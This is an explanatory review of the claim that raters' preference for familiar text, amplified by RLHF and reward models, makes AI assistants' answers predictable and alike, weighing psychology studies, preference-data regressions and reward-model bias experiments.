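# Typicality bias in human preference data and the common style of AI assistants

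## What is the claim about raters and assistant style?

Typicality bias is a tendency to rate the more familiar of two equally good texts higher. In research on AI assistants, the claim is that the people who compare a model's responses during its training have this bias, and that it helps explain why assistants give such predictable answers. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of asking a model five times for a joke about coffee. The model can produce many different jokes, but all five times it says that the coffee filed a police report because it got mugged. The paper's explanation is that raters slightly prefer the best-known joke, and training amplifies that preference until the other jokes almost disappear.

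*Verbalized Sampling* appeared in 2026 at ICML, a major machine-learning conference. There is also a broader idea that raters' taste pushes developers toward the same narrow style, whatever each one intends, because nearly all of them train on ratings.

### How ratings shape an assistant

Every assistant starts as a base model, a language model trained only to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a huge collection of writing. Given a prompt, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. Together, these token probabilities determine the probability of each possible response, and the model answers by drawing a response from that distribution. A base model asked about coffee may reply with a joke, a recipe or another question, because it hasn't yet been trained to be helpful.

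Post-training is all the training that turns a base model into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example responses. According to Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the standard recipe when ChatGPT came out used about 10,000 such examples, mostly written by people.

Preference data are records of raters choosing the better of two responses from the fine-tuned model to the same prompt. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the prompt "Please suggest a drink", with one response recommending coffee and the other tea. A choice shows only that one response beat another, so a rater can legitimately prefer the better of two wrong answers. Raters also often disagree, and Xiao and colleagues cite disagreement rates of 23% and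 37% from two early projects. Some developers let raters mark how strongly they prefer a response, on a scale of up to eight points, but Lambert notes that training then reduces the mark to a win or loss. A mild liking for familiar phrasing then counts as much as a strong objection to an error.

Nobody can collect a human verdict on every response a model might give, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict what raters would choose. The usual method, the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, gives each response a score *r* and ties the share of raters who prefer A over B to the two scores:

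$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

Equal scores mean that raters split evenly. A gap of 0.04 means that 51% of raters prefer A, and a gap of 0.85 means that 70% do.

The last step, preference optimization, changes the assistant. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model produces responses, the reward model scores them, and training raises the probability of responses that score well. In an example from Xiao and colleagues, 51% of raters prefer one response and 49% prefer the other, and a model that only maximizes reward ends up giving the majority's response every time. Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this outcome "distribution collapse".

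Developers therefore subtract a KL penalty from the reward. It measures how far the new model's probabilities have drifted from the starting model's, and a weight called beta sets how much that drift lowers the reward. The penalty is largest when the new model often gives responses that the starting model would hardly ever give. A larger beta keeps the assistant closer to the starting model and leaves it less freedom to increase its reward. The starting model is usually the fine-tuned model, not the raw base model, as Lambert points out, so the penalty cannot preserve any variety that supervised fine-tuning has already removed.

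Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains directly on the preference data, without a reward model. It raises the probability of each winning response relative to the losing one. A frozen copy of the starting model serves as the baseline, and beta again controls how far the model moves from it.

Training now involves more steps than it did then. Lambert describes the leading models of 2026 as products of many rounds of training, including reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics where a program can check the answer. Language models used in place of raters, called AI judges, also supply some of the preference data, and developers have not disclosed how much. "Trained on human ratings" therefore describes today's assistants less precisely than it described those of 2022.

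### One model repeating itself, several models sounding alike

The coffee joke can illustrate two different things that writers on the subject often confuse. An assistant that tells the same joke five times in a row shows mode collapse, in which one model gives nearly the same answer each time although many answers would do. Cross-model similarity is when assistants from different companies all tell that joke. In a post about their paper, Zhang and colleagues show Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT all answering with the police-report joke, under the label "Mode Collapse in Action". The screenshots are evidence of cross-model similarity, but they include only one answer from each model, so we can't tell from them whether any model repeats itself.

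Neither phenomenon implies the other. If two models each spread their answers evenly over the same four jokes, they give the same joke a quarter of the time. If each then collapses onto a single joke, they always agree when both settle on the same one, but never agree when they settle on different ones, in which case collapse has made them less alike.

So mode collapse makes models similar to each other only where something steers them to the same answer. Typicality could plausibly do this, because developers train their base models on much the same public text, and the most familiar coffee joke is probably the same in all of them. Testing whether this happens requires comparing different models, since measurements of variety within one model can't show it.

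### The claim in four links

Laid out in full, the argument from raters to a common assistant style has four links:

1. Raters favor typical text. Given two equally good responses, they tend to choose the more familiar.
2. Training amplifies the preference, so that a slight lean in the data becomes a strong one in the model's output.
3. Every developer that trains on ratings inherits the bias, and their assistants grow alike.
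4. Stated design goals do not prevent it. A developer that sets out to build a distinctive assistant gets the common style anyway.

Zhang and colleagues test statistically for typicality bias in human ratings of equally correct responses, and they derive a formula for how training amplifies any such bias and narrows a model's output. Both arguments concern how a single model differs from its own base model. It is a further inference that different developers' assistants converge on one style, and another that the developers' intentions make no difference. Testing the first requires comparing different companies' assistants, and testing the second requires cases in which a developer aimed for a different style and either achieved it or failed.

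The bias could plausibly carry over from one developer to the next, because idiosyncratic tastes tend to cancel out across many raters, while a liking for the familiar would be common to raters whoever hires them. Instructions may not remove it. Developers give raters long documents on what to reward, but Lambert observes that some biases, such as a liking for flattery, come from people themselves and aren't covered by the instructions. He adds that others, such as a liking for long answers, are easier to detect and correct in training. Typicality bias could belong to either group.

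Some writers do extend the claim from one model to many, though not always by way of typicality. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) studies why models keep reusing the same character names. Its review of earlier work describes typicality bias as a root cause of mode collapse, then lists convergence among different models on open-ended questions as one of the consequences. The review makes this move from one model to many within a few sentences and gives no separate argument for it.

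Lambert goes further in *Why AI writing is mid*, an essay in his newsletter Interconnects. He blames the weakness of AI prose on "a structural limitation" in how developers train models and in the markets they serve. He argues that averaging preferences over many users suppresses quirks, and that people paid per item to produce training data have a reason to pass over rich answers that take longer to read. He finds much the same style in GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and the large Qwen models, from three companies in two countries, and attributes it almost entirely to post-training. He does not list familiarity itself as a cause, and he thinks developers' intentions can make a difference. He credits Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi K2 models, with careful work on writing, and he thinks a company willing to rebuild its whole post-training process could do better. He thinks companies hold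 back because good prose earns little money and they will not sacrifice mathematics or coding ability for it. His account supports a weaker version of the fourth link, in which design goals fail mostly because companies have little financial reason to pursue them.

Astral Codex Ten's *Nostalgebraist's Hydrogen Jukeboxes*, an essay on AI fiction, instead describes raters as readers with minimal training who favor showy writing, such as a shadow that unspools from a character's feet or an abstract noun paired with a concrete one. The same tricks appear in several models' writing. If raters reward such sentences, they reward text that a base model would presumably assign low probability, which is close to the opposite of typicality bias. The two explanations still partly overlap, since many of the stock images (echoes, whispers, heartbeats) are clichés. The essay infers how developers trained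 these models rather than documenting it.

Two assistants may also have similar styles because one learned from the other, rather than because their raters share a bias. Gwern Branwen's web page *Generative AI mode collapse* points out that researchers and companies use ChatGPT heavily to write and rate training data, often for competing models. Those models then pick up ChatGPT's narrowness, even if their developers never use RLHF. For example, Tülu 3, an open recipe that Lambert describes in detail, uses roughly one million fine-tuning examples, most of them synthetic, including some written by GPT-4o.

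### Where the idea came from

The term mode collapse comes from work on an earlier kind of image generator, which tended to produce only a narrow part of the range of pictures it should. Janus, a pseudonymous researcher then at the AI safety company Conjecture, brought the term into the discussion of assistants with *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022). Janus asked two OpenAI models for a random integer between 0 and 100. The base model davinci spread its answers fairly evenly, with a slight lean toward 42, while text-davinci-002, which had gone through post-training, strongly favored 97. Janus also found little relation between the two models' rankings of the numbers. This result does not fit well with a typicality explanation, under which a model should collapse onto whatever its base model already favored.

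Janus had blamed RLHF, and then learned that OpenAI had not used RLHF on text-davinci-002. OpenAI had fine-tuned that model on highly rated samples, so ratings had still shaped it. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode collapse*, a reply from Conjecture, reported that the pull toward 97 was absent in text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. In the comments, Branwen objected to using the model's uncertainty about the next token as the measure. He argued that it would miss stories that vary word by word but all end the same way.

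Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, later compared the stages of training in controlled experiments and found less varied output after RLHF than after supervised fine-tuning. For a while, most explanations attributed this loss of variety to the algorithm. Xiao and colleagues argued that the KL penalty introduces a bias even when the reward model represents raters perfectly, because the starting model's preferences carry over into the result. For example, suppose a starting model recommends apples over oranges 70% of the time, and raters prefer apples by the same 70 to 30. With beta set to 1, training multiplies the two sets of odds to give 49 to 9, so the finished model recommends apples about 84% of the time.

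In 2025, Zhang and colleagues argued that bias in the ratings may narrow a model's output "even with a perfect reward model and optimization process". Xiao and colleagues also consider a reward model that predicts raters without error, but the two groups interpret the raters' choices differently. Xiao and colleagues treat the 70-to-30 split as the target, which training overshoots. Zhang and colleagues argue that part of the split doesn't reflect quality, so a model that matched the raters exactly would still favor familiar responses too much.

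The algorithmic explanation still has support. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, a 2026 ICLR paper, analyzes training with a weak penalty and several equally rewarded answers, and finds that the objective itself tends to favor a concentrated result. Zhang and colleagues allow for this in their review of earlier work, where they write that typicality bias "exacerbates the algorithmic causes", a more modest claim than their abstract's description of the bias as a "fundamental" driver. They added a hypothesis about people, versions of which psychologists had been testing since the 1960s.

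## Do people prefer text that is familiar?

People tend to like what they have seen before and what they can take in easily. The effects are mostly modest, though, and some fade or reverse when people have time to look, know the field, or have seen the same thing too often. Zhang and colleagues base their hypothesis about raters on four ideas from psychology: that people like things more after repeated exposure, judge by what comes easily to mind, think better of what is easy to process, and are less critical of what fits their existing ideas. The experiments behind these ideas mostly used made-up words, pictures and product descriptions, so applying the results to a person comparing two chatbot answers requires a further inference.

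One of the four ideas, the availability heuristic, is only loosely related to the question. Tversky and Kahneman described it in 1973 as the habit of estimating how common something is from how easily examples come to mind. It concerns judgments of frequency, and a person can think a phrase is very common without liking it.

### Repeated exposure

Zajonc (1968), in *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure*, proposed that seeing something repeatedly, even without any reward, is enough to make people like it more. In his first experiment, 72 people learned to pronounce seven-letter nonsense words that he told them were Turkish. Each participant saw some words 25 times and others ten, five, two, one or zero times, for about two seconds each time. Zajonc then told them that the words were adjectives and asked them to guess, on a seven-point scale, whether each meant something good or bad. He varied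 which words each group saw most, so a word that one group saw 25 times was new to another. All 12 words got better ratings when people had seen them often.

Ease of pronunciation might have explained this result, so Zajonc repeated the experiment with Chinese-like characters that participants only looked at. The effect appeared for 11 of the 12 characters. It also appeared for nine of 12 yearbook photographs of men, when he asked participants how much they might like the person.

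Robert Bornstein's 1989 meta-analysis pooled two decades of experiments and found a correlation of 0.26 between exposure and liking, which means that about 7% of the variation in liking is associated with exposure. A later meta-analysis pooled 268 curves from 81 articles and found that liking typically rises with exposure and then falls. In *When twice is better than once*, people liked an item more when they saw it again after a few other items, but not when they saw it twice in a row.

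In 1966 Amster and Glasman ran a similar experiment with ordinary English words and found no effect, which is the most awkward result for the idea that people prefer familiar text. It didn't surprise Zajonc, who thought that liking rises with the logarithm of exposure. If someone has already seen a word a thousand times, seeing it a few more times should change almost nothing.

A rater normally reads each response once, so any advantage for familiar text has to come from a lifetime of reading. Zajonc also found a correlation of 0.83, across 555 adjectives, between how favorable people thought a word was and the logarithm of its frequency in print. As he acknowledged, this doesn't establish the direction of cause, since people may write more about pleasant things.

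An experiment by Frincke and Johnson (1960), which Zajonc describes, is closer to what a rater does. They gave people 108 pairs of words that sound the same and asked them to choose the more pleasantly toned word in each pair. People chose the more common word in 1,836 of 3,132 choices, or 59%. In the Bradley–Terry–Luce model that reward models use, that rate corresponds to a score gap of about 0.35. The words in a pair differ in meaning as well as frequency, so meaning may explain some of the preference.

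### Ease of processing and the typical example

People may like familiar things because they are easier to process. Psychologists use the term processing fluency for how easily someone perceives or understands something. In *Processing Fluency and Aesthetic Pleasure*, Reber, Schwarz and Winkielman (2004) argue that the more fluently people process something, the more they like it. On their account, repetition, symmetry, sharp contrast and typicality all increase liking by making things easier to process.

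The best evidence that people like things that are easy to process comes from experiments that vary the ease without changing the object. Winkielman and Fazendeiro showed people pictures of common objects, each just after a string of letters. People liked a picture most when the letters spelled its name ("dog", then a dog), less when they spelled a related word ("key", then a lock), and least when they spelled an unrelated word ("snow", then a desk). The effect disappeared when the experimenters told participants that background music might be influencing their feelings. Participants had apparently attributed the slight pleasure of easy processing to the picture, and stopped once they could attribute it to the music.

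Some fluency effects also weaken when people look for longer. Reber and Schwarz showed people circles for 0.3, 1, 3 or 10 seconds. People found circles that contrasted strongly with the background more attractive at the short durations but not at ten seconds, when all the circles were easy to see. Raters usually spend more than ten seconds on a response, so how easy the text is to see probably matters little. How easy the argument is to follow could still matter, because each sentence is new when the reader gets to it.

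The size of the effect depends heavily on the materials. In an experiment reported in *When Challenging Art Gets Liked*, 24 participants at the University of Vienna preferred a set of easily processed portraits to a more demanding set. The choice of set accounted for about 45% of the variance in liking once other factors were set aside, which is a very large effect. But the two sets may have differed in more than ease, and seeing the portraits a second time did not raise liking. The difference in liking between two competent answers to the same question is likely to be much smaller.

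Fluency affects judgments of truth as well as liking. Alter and Oppenheimer (2009), in *Uniting the Tribes of Fluency to Form a Metacognitive Nation*, reviewed many ways of making things easier to process and concluded that they have much the same consequences. For example, people rate a statement as truer when it is easier to read. If so, a smoothly worded answer could seem more accurate to a rater as well as nicer. In later experiments, reported in *Truth is in the mind, but beauty is in the eye*, the effect depended on whether the source of the ease matched the kind of judgment. Winkielman, Jasko and Yoo (2025) add that it depends on what people expect and whether they want certainty.

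Research on prototypes comes closest to the claim about raters. Fazendeiro and Winkielman had people study random dot patterns that were all variations on a prototype they were not shown. Participants later preferred the prototype to other new patterns and wrongly remembered having seen it. Electrodes on their faces also picked up more activity in the muscle that produces a smile when they saw the prototype. Other researchers have found that people prefer typical color patches, furniture, dogs, birds and watches. Repp mixed recordings by several musicians into one averaged performance, and listeners rated it highly. A base model's most probable response is a bit like that recording, a composite of what many people usually write.

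Training in a field changes the preference for what is familiar. Smith and Melara found that novices preferred prototypical chord progressions and experts did not. Reber and colleagues suggest that experts find complex work easier to process because they have encountered so much of it. They also suggest that experts judge by norms of good taste, so they may rate something simple lower even while they enjoy it.

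### When people prefer something new

Plenty of evidence goes against a general preference for the familiar. The psychologist Daniel Berlyne found that people like moderately complex patterns better than very simple or very complex ones, so a graph of liking against complexity is an upside-down U. Reber and colleagues think fluency, the ease of processing something, can account for this. When a pattern is very simple, people know why it feels easy and don't take the ease as a sign of beauty. When a pattern is more complex, the ease surprises them and they attribute it to beauty. Past a certain point, the pattern becomes hard to process and the pleasure disappears. Repetition can reduce liking in a similar way. In an experiment by Van den Bergh and Vrana, liking grew over nine exposures. After 27, it had risen if the repetition was hard to notice and fallen if it was obvious.

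People and animals turn toward a new object before a familiar one, but Zajonc took this as a check for danger, not a sign of liking. He cites experiments by Harrison in which the things one group explored most were things another group liked less. However, Graf and Landwehr (2017) point out in *Aesthetic Pleasure versus Aesthetic Interest* that other research links liking itself to things that are hard to process. They treat pleasure and interest as different responses. A rating form that asks only which answer is better doesn't record which of the two the rater felt.

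Hekkert, Snelders and van Wieringen (2003), in *Most advanced, yet acceptable*, asked people to judge the typicality, novelty and attractiveness of consumer products. Neither typicality nor novelty correlated significantly with attractiveness on its own, because typical products are seldom novel and the two effects offset each other. With one held constant statistically, the other predicted attractiveness strongly, and both mattered about equally. People preferred novel designs as long as the novelty did not make the product a poor example of its kind. Unlike in the music research, expertise did not shift the balance.

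A base model's probabilities are an imperfect measure of what people find familiar, because text can be improbable for different reasons. A coffee joke can be improbable because it is original or because it is barely a coffee joke. Hekkert and colleagues' results suggest that people would like the originality and dislike the poor fit. A measured preference for probable text could therefore be a preference for text that does what the prompt asked.

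Zhang and colleagues also cite *Schema Congruity as a Basis for Product Evaluation* (Meyers-Levy and Tybout, 1989) for the idea that people accept information that fits their beliefs with less critical thought. Meyers-Levy and Tybout gave people descriptions of new drinks that matched their expectations of the category, departed from them moderately, or clashed with them. Other researchers usually cite the paper for its finding that people rated the moderate mismatch highest. It draws on George Mandler's theory that a perfect match produces mild liking and little thought, while working out a small mismatch is satisfying in itself. The paper therefore supports the claim about less thought, but it counts against the idea that people like the most conventional version best, and agrees better with Berlyne and with Hekkert and colleagues.

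### Readers judging AI and human writing

Studies of readers give more direct evidence, because they use real text. *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* (Porter and Machery, 2024) compared poems by ten well-known poets with poems that ChatGPT 3.5 wrote in the same poets' styles. When 1,634 people guessed whether each poem came from a person or a machine, they were right 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Another 696 people rated the poems, and on average they rated the AI poems higher on qualities such as rhythm and beauty. Porter and Machery suggest that the readers, who were not poetry experts, found the AI poems easier to understand and sometimes mistook the difficulty of the human poems for incoherence produced by a machine.

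That explanation fits the fluency research well, but Porter and Machery did not vary difficulty while holding the rest of the poem fixed. Their poets ranged from Chaucer to the present, and a modern reader may struggle with Chaucer for reasons unrelated to a taste for typical phrasing. People also gave lower ratings when told that a poem was by AI.

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared the preferences of expert and lay readers. Graduate-trained writers and AI models each imitated award-winning authors, and 159 readers chose between the passages without knowing who had written them. When the models worked only from a prompt with instructions and examples, the experts strongly preferred the human passages. On writing quality, the odds ratio for the AI text was 0.13, where 1 means no preference.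 Lay readers' choices were mixed.

After the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT on each author's complete works, the experts' preference reversed, with an odds ratio of 1.87 in favor of the AI text. Lay readers' preferences moved in the same direction. The researchers attributed the change to the loss of habits typical of AI prose, such as frequent clichés.

So experts penalize stock phrasing that lay readers tolerate, much as trained musicians lose the preference for standard chords. But lay readers don't seem strongly attached to predictable prose, because a model gained ground with them after learning one author's style. They seem to put up with clichés more than they seek them out. On this evidence, lay raters would push a developer's model weakly away from a generic style, and perhaps somewhat toward easy reading.

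### From the laboratory to rating work

Several conditions of rating work favor the bias. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people often construct a preference on the spot from whatever seems relevant, and that time pressure encourages snap judgments. They accept that raters probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. But the typicality hypothesis concerns responses that are about equally good, where a small feeling of ease is more likely to decide the choice. They also show that filtering out the most inconsistent raters, who may have no settled view, reversed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The figure for judgments of style could be higher or lower.

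Warning raters about the bias might not remove it. People discount a feeling of ease when they can trace it to something irrelevant, like background music. Schwarz suggests that they keep relying on it when it comes from the thing they are judging, as with a typical example, because it then seems relevant. Reber and colleagues note that this still needs testing. Asking raters to explain their choices might reduce the bias more. Wilson and colleagues found that people who had to say why they liked a poster chose differently from people who didn't, but enjoyed their poster less once they had it at home. Explained preferences may therefore be less biased toward easy text but no better at predicting what users will enjoy.

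Of the research findings on familiarity, boredom with repetition carries over least to preference ratings. Someone who asks an assistant for five coffee jokes and gets the same one each time no longer enjoys the repetition. But the rater who approved that joke may have seen it only once, next to one alternative, and had no reason to mark it down for being the joke the model always tells. Because raters judge pairs one at a time, they can favor a response that users will tire of.

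Raters who work through hundreds of pairs see the same openings, layouts and phrases again and again, usually with other material in between. The exposure experiments suggest that this repetition would at first make them like the assistant's habits more, then less once they noticed the pattern. Experienced raters could therefore prefer familiar text either more or less strongly than new raters do.

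## How strongly does preference data reward typical text?

In the preference data that researchers have examined, the preferred response is also the more typical one in roughly 52% to 62% of pairs. This may be partly because people like what is familiar, as psychologists find in the laboratory, and partly because probable text is often better. The tests so far do not cleanly separate these two explanations. Reward models and AI judges favor several surface features more strongly than people do, and some judges also rate predictable wording more highly.

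### The HelpSteer regression

Zhang and colleagues tested their hypothesis mainly on HelpSteer, a dataset from the chipmaker NVIDIA in which people scored each response for correctness and, separately, for overall helpfulness. The test starts from an assumption about what makes up a response's reward:

$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) + \epsilon$$

Here *r*(*y*) is the reward for response *y* to a given prompt, *r*<sub>true</sub>(*y*) is the response's true quality, π<sub>ref</sub>(*y*) is the probability that a base model gives the response, and ε is noise that depends only on the prompt. The weight α measures typicality bias. When α is positive, the more probable of two equally good responses gets the higher reward, and when α is zero, they get the same reward.

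Nobody can observe real quality directly, so Zhang and colleagues used the correctness score as a proxy. They formed 6,874 pairs of responses from HelpSteer's training set, where both responses in a pair answered the same prompt and had the same correctness score. The noise term cancels within a pair because the prompt is the same, and quality cancels too if equal correctness means equal quality. That leaves typicality as the only term in the formula that could explain why one response got the higher helpfulness score.

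They measured typicality with two base models, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and Z.ai's GLM 4.5, as the average log probability per token in each response. Averaging keeps long responses from looking improbable just because they have more tokens. But the formula above uses the total log probability, so the fitted α doesn't carry over directly to a calculation about training.

The regression is the Bradley–Terry model that reward models use, with the difference in average log-probability, ℓ, in place of a difference in scores:

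$$P(A \text{ rated more helpful than } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(\ell_A - \ell_B)}}$$

The fitted α is the value that makes the raters' actual scores most likely. It was 0.57 with Llama and 0.65 with GLM, each with a standard error of 0.07, so chance is a very unlikely explanation for either result.

Zhang and colleagues found that when the difference in typicality between two responses is one standard deviation, the more typical response's odds of getting the higher helpfulness score rise by a factor of 1.42 under Llama and 1.47 under GLM. Those numbers imply a standard deviation of about 0.6, which means that the base model gave each token of the more typical response, on average, about 1.8 times the probability it gave each token of the other. At that difference, the more typical response gets the higher score about 59% of the time.

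The paper also describes the effect as a gain of 17 to 19 percentage points in the chance of winning. That is the difference between a response one standard deviation more typical than its rival and a response one standard deviation less typical. A response one standard deviation more typical than its rival therefore has a chance of winning about nine points above even.

A second version used all 28,283 pairs of responses to the same prompt, including those with different correctness scores, and added the difference in correctness as another predictor. The coefficients fell slightly, to 0.46 and 0.49, but the odds ratios per standard deviation rose to 1.80 and 1.83 because responses in the full set differ about twice as much in typicality as those in the matched pairs. One likely reason for the wider spread is that wrong or garbled responses tend to be improbable. If so, differences in probability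 in this dataset partly reflect differences in quality.

The regression also excludes pairs with equal helpfulness scores, because its outcome is which of two responses scored higher. Raters who gave two equally correct responses the same score showed no typicality bias, so counting them would make the average effect smaller.

### How often the winner is the more probable response

Most preference datasets have no separate score for correctness. For a broader check, Zhang and colleagues therefore used a simpler measure, the typicality bias rate, which is the share of pairs in which the preferred response is also the one that a base model finds more probable. A rate of 50% would mean no relation between the two. They drew 2,500 pairs from each of four datasets and scored them with five base models, with these results in percent:

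| Dataset | Who judged | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | People | 56.4 | 54.3 | 54.2 | 52.4 | 51.6 |
| HelpSteer2 | People | 59.8 | 58.4 | 56.2 | 57.8 | 60.8 |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 59.5 | 60.2 | 58.0 | 57.5 | 59.0 |
| Skywork | People and AI | 59.6 | 59.6 | 58.8 | 59.6 | 61.7 |

The paper summarizes these rates as consistently 4 to 12 points above chance. The upper figure is right, but two of the TL;DR rates are only 1.6 and 2.4 points above chance. With 2,500 pairs, random variation can move a rate by about two points in either direction, so the lowest result is compatible with no bias.

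TL;DR, an OpenAI dataset in which people compared summaries, has the lowest rate under every base model, averaging 54%. HelpSteer2, in which people scored full chatbot responses, averages 59%, as does UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 was the judge. Because the two human-rated datasets differ much more from each other than HelpSteer2 does from UltraFeedback, what the raters read seems to matter more than whether they were human. Summaries of the same text are fairly short and look alike, while full answers can differ a lot in length and layout, which may explain some of the higher rate.

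Skywork has the highest average, 60%, but it isn't a fully independent case. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) note in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* that it combines several existing datasets, including HelpSteer2. In the 2,500 Skywork pairs they examined, when only one response used list-style formatting, it won 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, it won 54.4% of the time. Typicality therefore predicts the winner better than jargon does, but not as well as list-style formatting.

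Zhang and colleagues add that larger base models show higher rates. This holds for TL;DR, where the rate rises from about 52% under the smallest models to 56% under the largest. But in HelpSteer2 and Skywork, Qwen3 4B has the highest rate, and it is one of the two smallest models.

This second test doesn't control for correctness or anything else. A preferred response may be more probable simply because the other one was wrong. The rates show that raters' choices agree with a base model's probabilities somewhat more often than chance, which is a weaker finding than a preference for the more probable of two equally good responses.

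### Is probable text simply better?

The HelpSteer regression treats two responses with the same correctness score as equally good. But a correct answer can still ramble, miss the point of the question or stop halfway, and a rater who marks it down for that isn't showing a preference for familiar text. HelpSteer's raters also scored coherence, complexity and verbosity, but the regression doesn't use those scores. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that even "helpful" is ambiguous, since one rater may take it to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. Two equally correct responses can differ in all of these ways.

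The distinction matters for mode collapse. If raters favor probable text only because it tends to be clearer, they have no reason to favor the best-known coffee joke over another that is just as clear and funny. Training on their choices would then reward clarity without pushing the model toward one joke.

A clean test would need pairs of responses that are equally good but differ in how predictable they are. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tried to build such pairs and could not. They had Zephyr, a small open assistant model, write very short stories, and they measured how surprising each story was to the base version of another model, OLMo-2. They then tried three ways of getting less predictable stories:

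- They raised the sampling temperature, a setting that makes a model choose unlikely words more often, from 1.0 to 1.3. The stories became much less predictable. In a blind reading of four pairs, the new stories scored 2, 3, 4 and 4 out of 5 for coherence, and the ordinary ones all scored 5. In one of the new stories, a river on a map turns out not to have existed for centuries, and the story then asks why it is missing from the map.
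- They kept the ordinary settings and paired stories that happened to differ in predictability. In the four pairs with the widest gaps, two of the less predictable stories scored only 1 and 2. One described a clock as a neon display and then, a sentence later, as a metal ball.
- They asked the model for a story that it would give less than a 10% probability. On average this didn't make the stories less predictable at all.

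Nik Khah and Bahreini read eight pairs of stories and judged the more predictable story better in six and more creative in six. The sample is small, they were the only raters, and they had picked four of the pairs for being extreme. Median coherence was similar for the less predictable stories (4) and the more predictable ones (3.75), so the preference came largely from a few incoherent stories. Still, the result shows how a sensible rater can produce a typicality bias rate above 50%. HelpSteer dates from 2023, when models wrote incoherent text more often than they do now, so its raters probably saw many such responses.

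However, quality doesn't keep rising with probability. Nik Khah and Bahreini cite earlier work in which generated text got worse at both very low and very high probabilities, and very probable text can become repetitive. A single coefficient can't represent this rise and fall.

Length is another possible source of the effect. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024; a different Zhang) reports on about 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers. Winning responses averaged 192 words and losing ones 160. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) also reports a consistent but modest preference for longer responses.

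If raters prefer longer answers, a regression on average log-probability per token may attribute some of that preference to typicality. The first few words of a text are the hardest to predict, since the model has little context for them, and they make up a smaller share of a long response. When Nik Khah and Bahreini first scored stories without their prompts, a story consisting of the single word "Silence" came out as extremely surprising just because it was short. Including the prompt reduces the problem, but later words still usually have more context to help predict them than earlier ones do.

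Controlling for length wouldn't be enough, because longer responses are sometimes better. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers made reward models less sensitive to length. The models became less accurate overall, and their failure rate more than doubled on prompts where raters had favored the longer response. The paper also argues more broadly that features such as length, flattery and a confident tone tend to occur together, and that each carries some information about quality. Typicality probably occurs with these features too, and carries some information about quality itself.

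Other flaws in the test would make α too small. Typical wording may have raised the correctness scores as well as the helpfulness scores, because statements that are easy to read seem truer. Matching on correctness would then remove part of the bias that the regression is meant to detect. Good answers also often contain names, figures and other details to which a base model assigns low probability, while a vague answer can consist entirely of probable phrases. Raters who reward detail would therefore lower α even if they also preferred familiar phrasing.

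The regression is good evidence that typicality predicts helpfulness scores among equally correct responses, but much weaker evidence about why it does. As of December 2026, no independent group appears to have published a replication or a version with more controls.

### What reward models add

A reward model generalizes from its raters' choices, and it can give an easily detected feature more weight than the raters did. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues showed that a small amount of data is enough to cause this. They removed every example that contained a list from a set of UltraFeedback pairs and trained a reward model on the rest. They then gave it pairs of responses that were identical except that one used a list. The model favored the list 51% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

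Next they added pairs in which the response with a list always won. When these made up 0.7% of the training data, or at most about 500 pairs, the reward model favored lists 77.5% of the time. The same share of pairs favoring bold text raised its preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%. A reward model would probably pick up a typicality bias less easily, because the added pairs isolated one visible feature, whereas typicality is spread across the whole wording of a response. But the experiment shows that a small skew in the data can give a reward model a strong preference.

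The starting figure of 57.5% for bold text comes from a reward model that had seen no examples with bold text in its preference data. Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, so a preference may come from that model rather than from raters.

Reward models also differ a good deal in the styles they favor. When Zhang, Xiong and colleagues compared several public ones, most strongly favored bold text, but one favored emojis 15% of the time and another 97% of the time. Developers who rely on different reward models could therefore push their assistants toward different habits.

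Bharadwaj and colleagues compared reward models with people more directly. They studied five features: length, list structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each one, they had a language model rewrite a response to exaggerate the feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. Because both versions were rewritten, a difference in their scores should come mostly from the feature itself. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and four reward models, all trained on Skywork data, scored the same pairs.

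On average, the reward models preferred the exaggerated version in more than 60% of pairs, and their choice differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of cases. They differed least on list structure, about 15% of the time, and most on jargon and vagueness, more than half the time. Across the five features, having more of a feature correlated at +0.36 with the reward model's choice and at −0.12 with the human one. People slightly disliked these features when nothing else changed, while the reward models fairly consistently scored them higher.

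None of the five features is the same as typicality. The reward models overrated both vague text and jargon, but vague text is probably more predictable than specific text, while jargon is probably less predictable than plain wording. The results support a general claim that reward models exaggerate surface features, but they don't show that reward models push toward whatever is most common.

Researchers could, however, use the rewriting method to test typicality bias itself. They could rewrite responses in less predictable words while keeping the content, length and layout the same, and ask people which version they prefer. This would probably be hard to do with a weak model, since Nik Khah and Bahreini had trouble making stories less predictable without damaging them.

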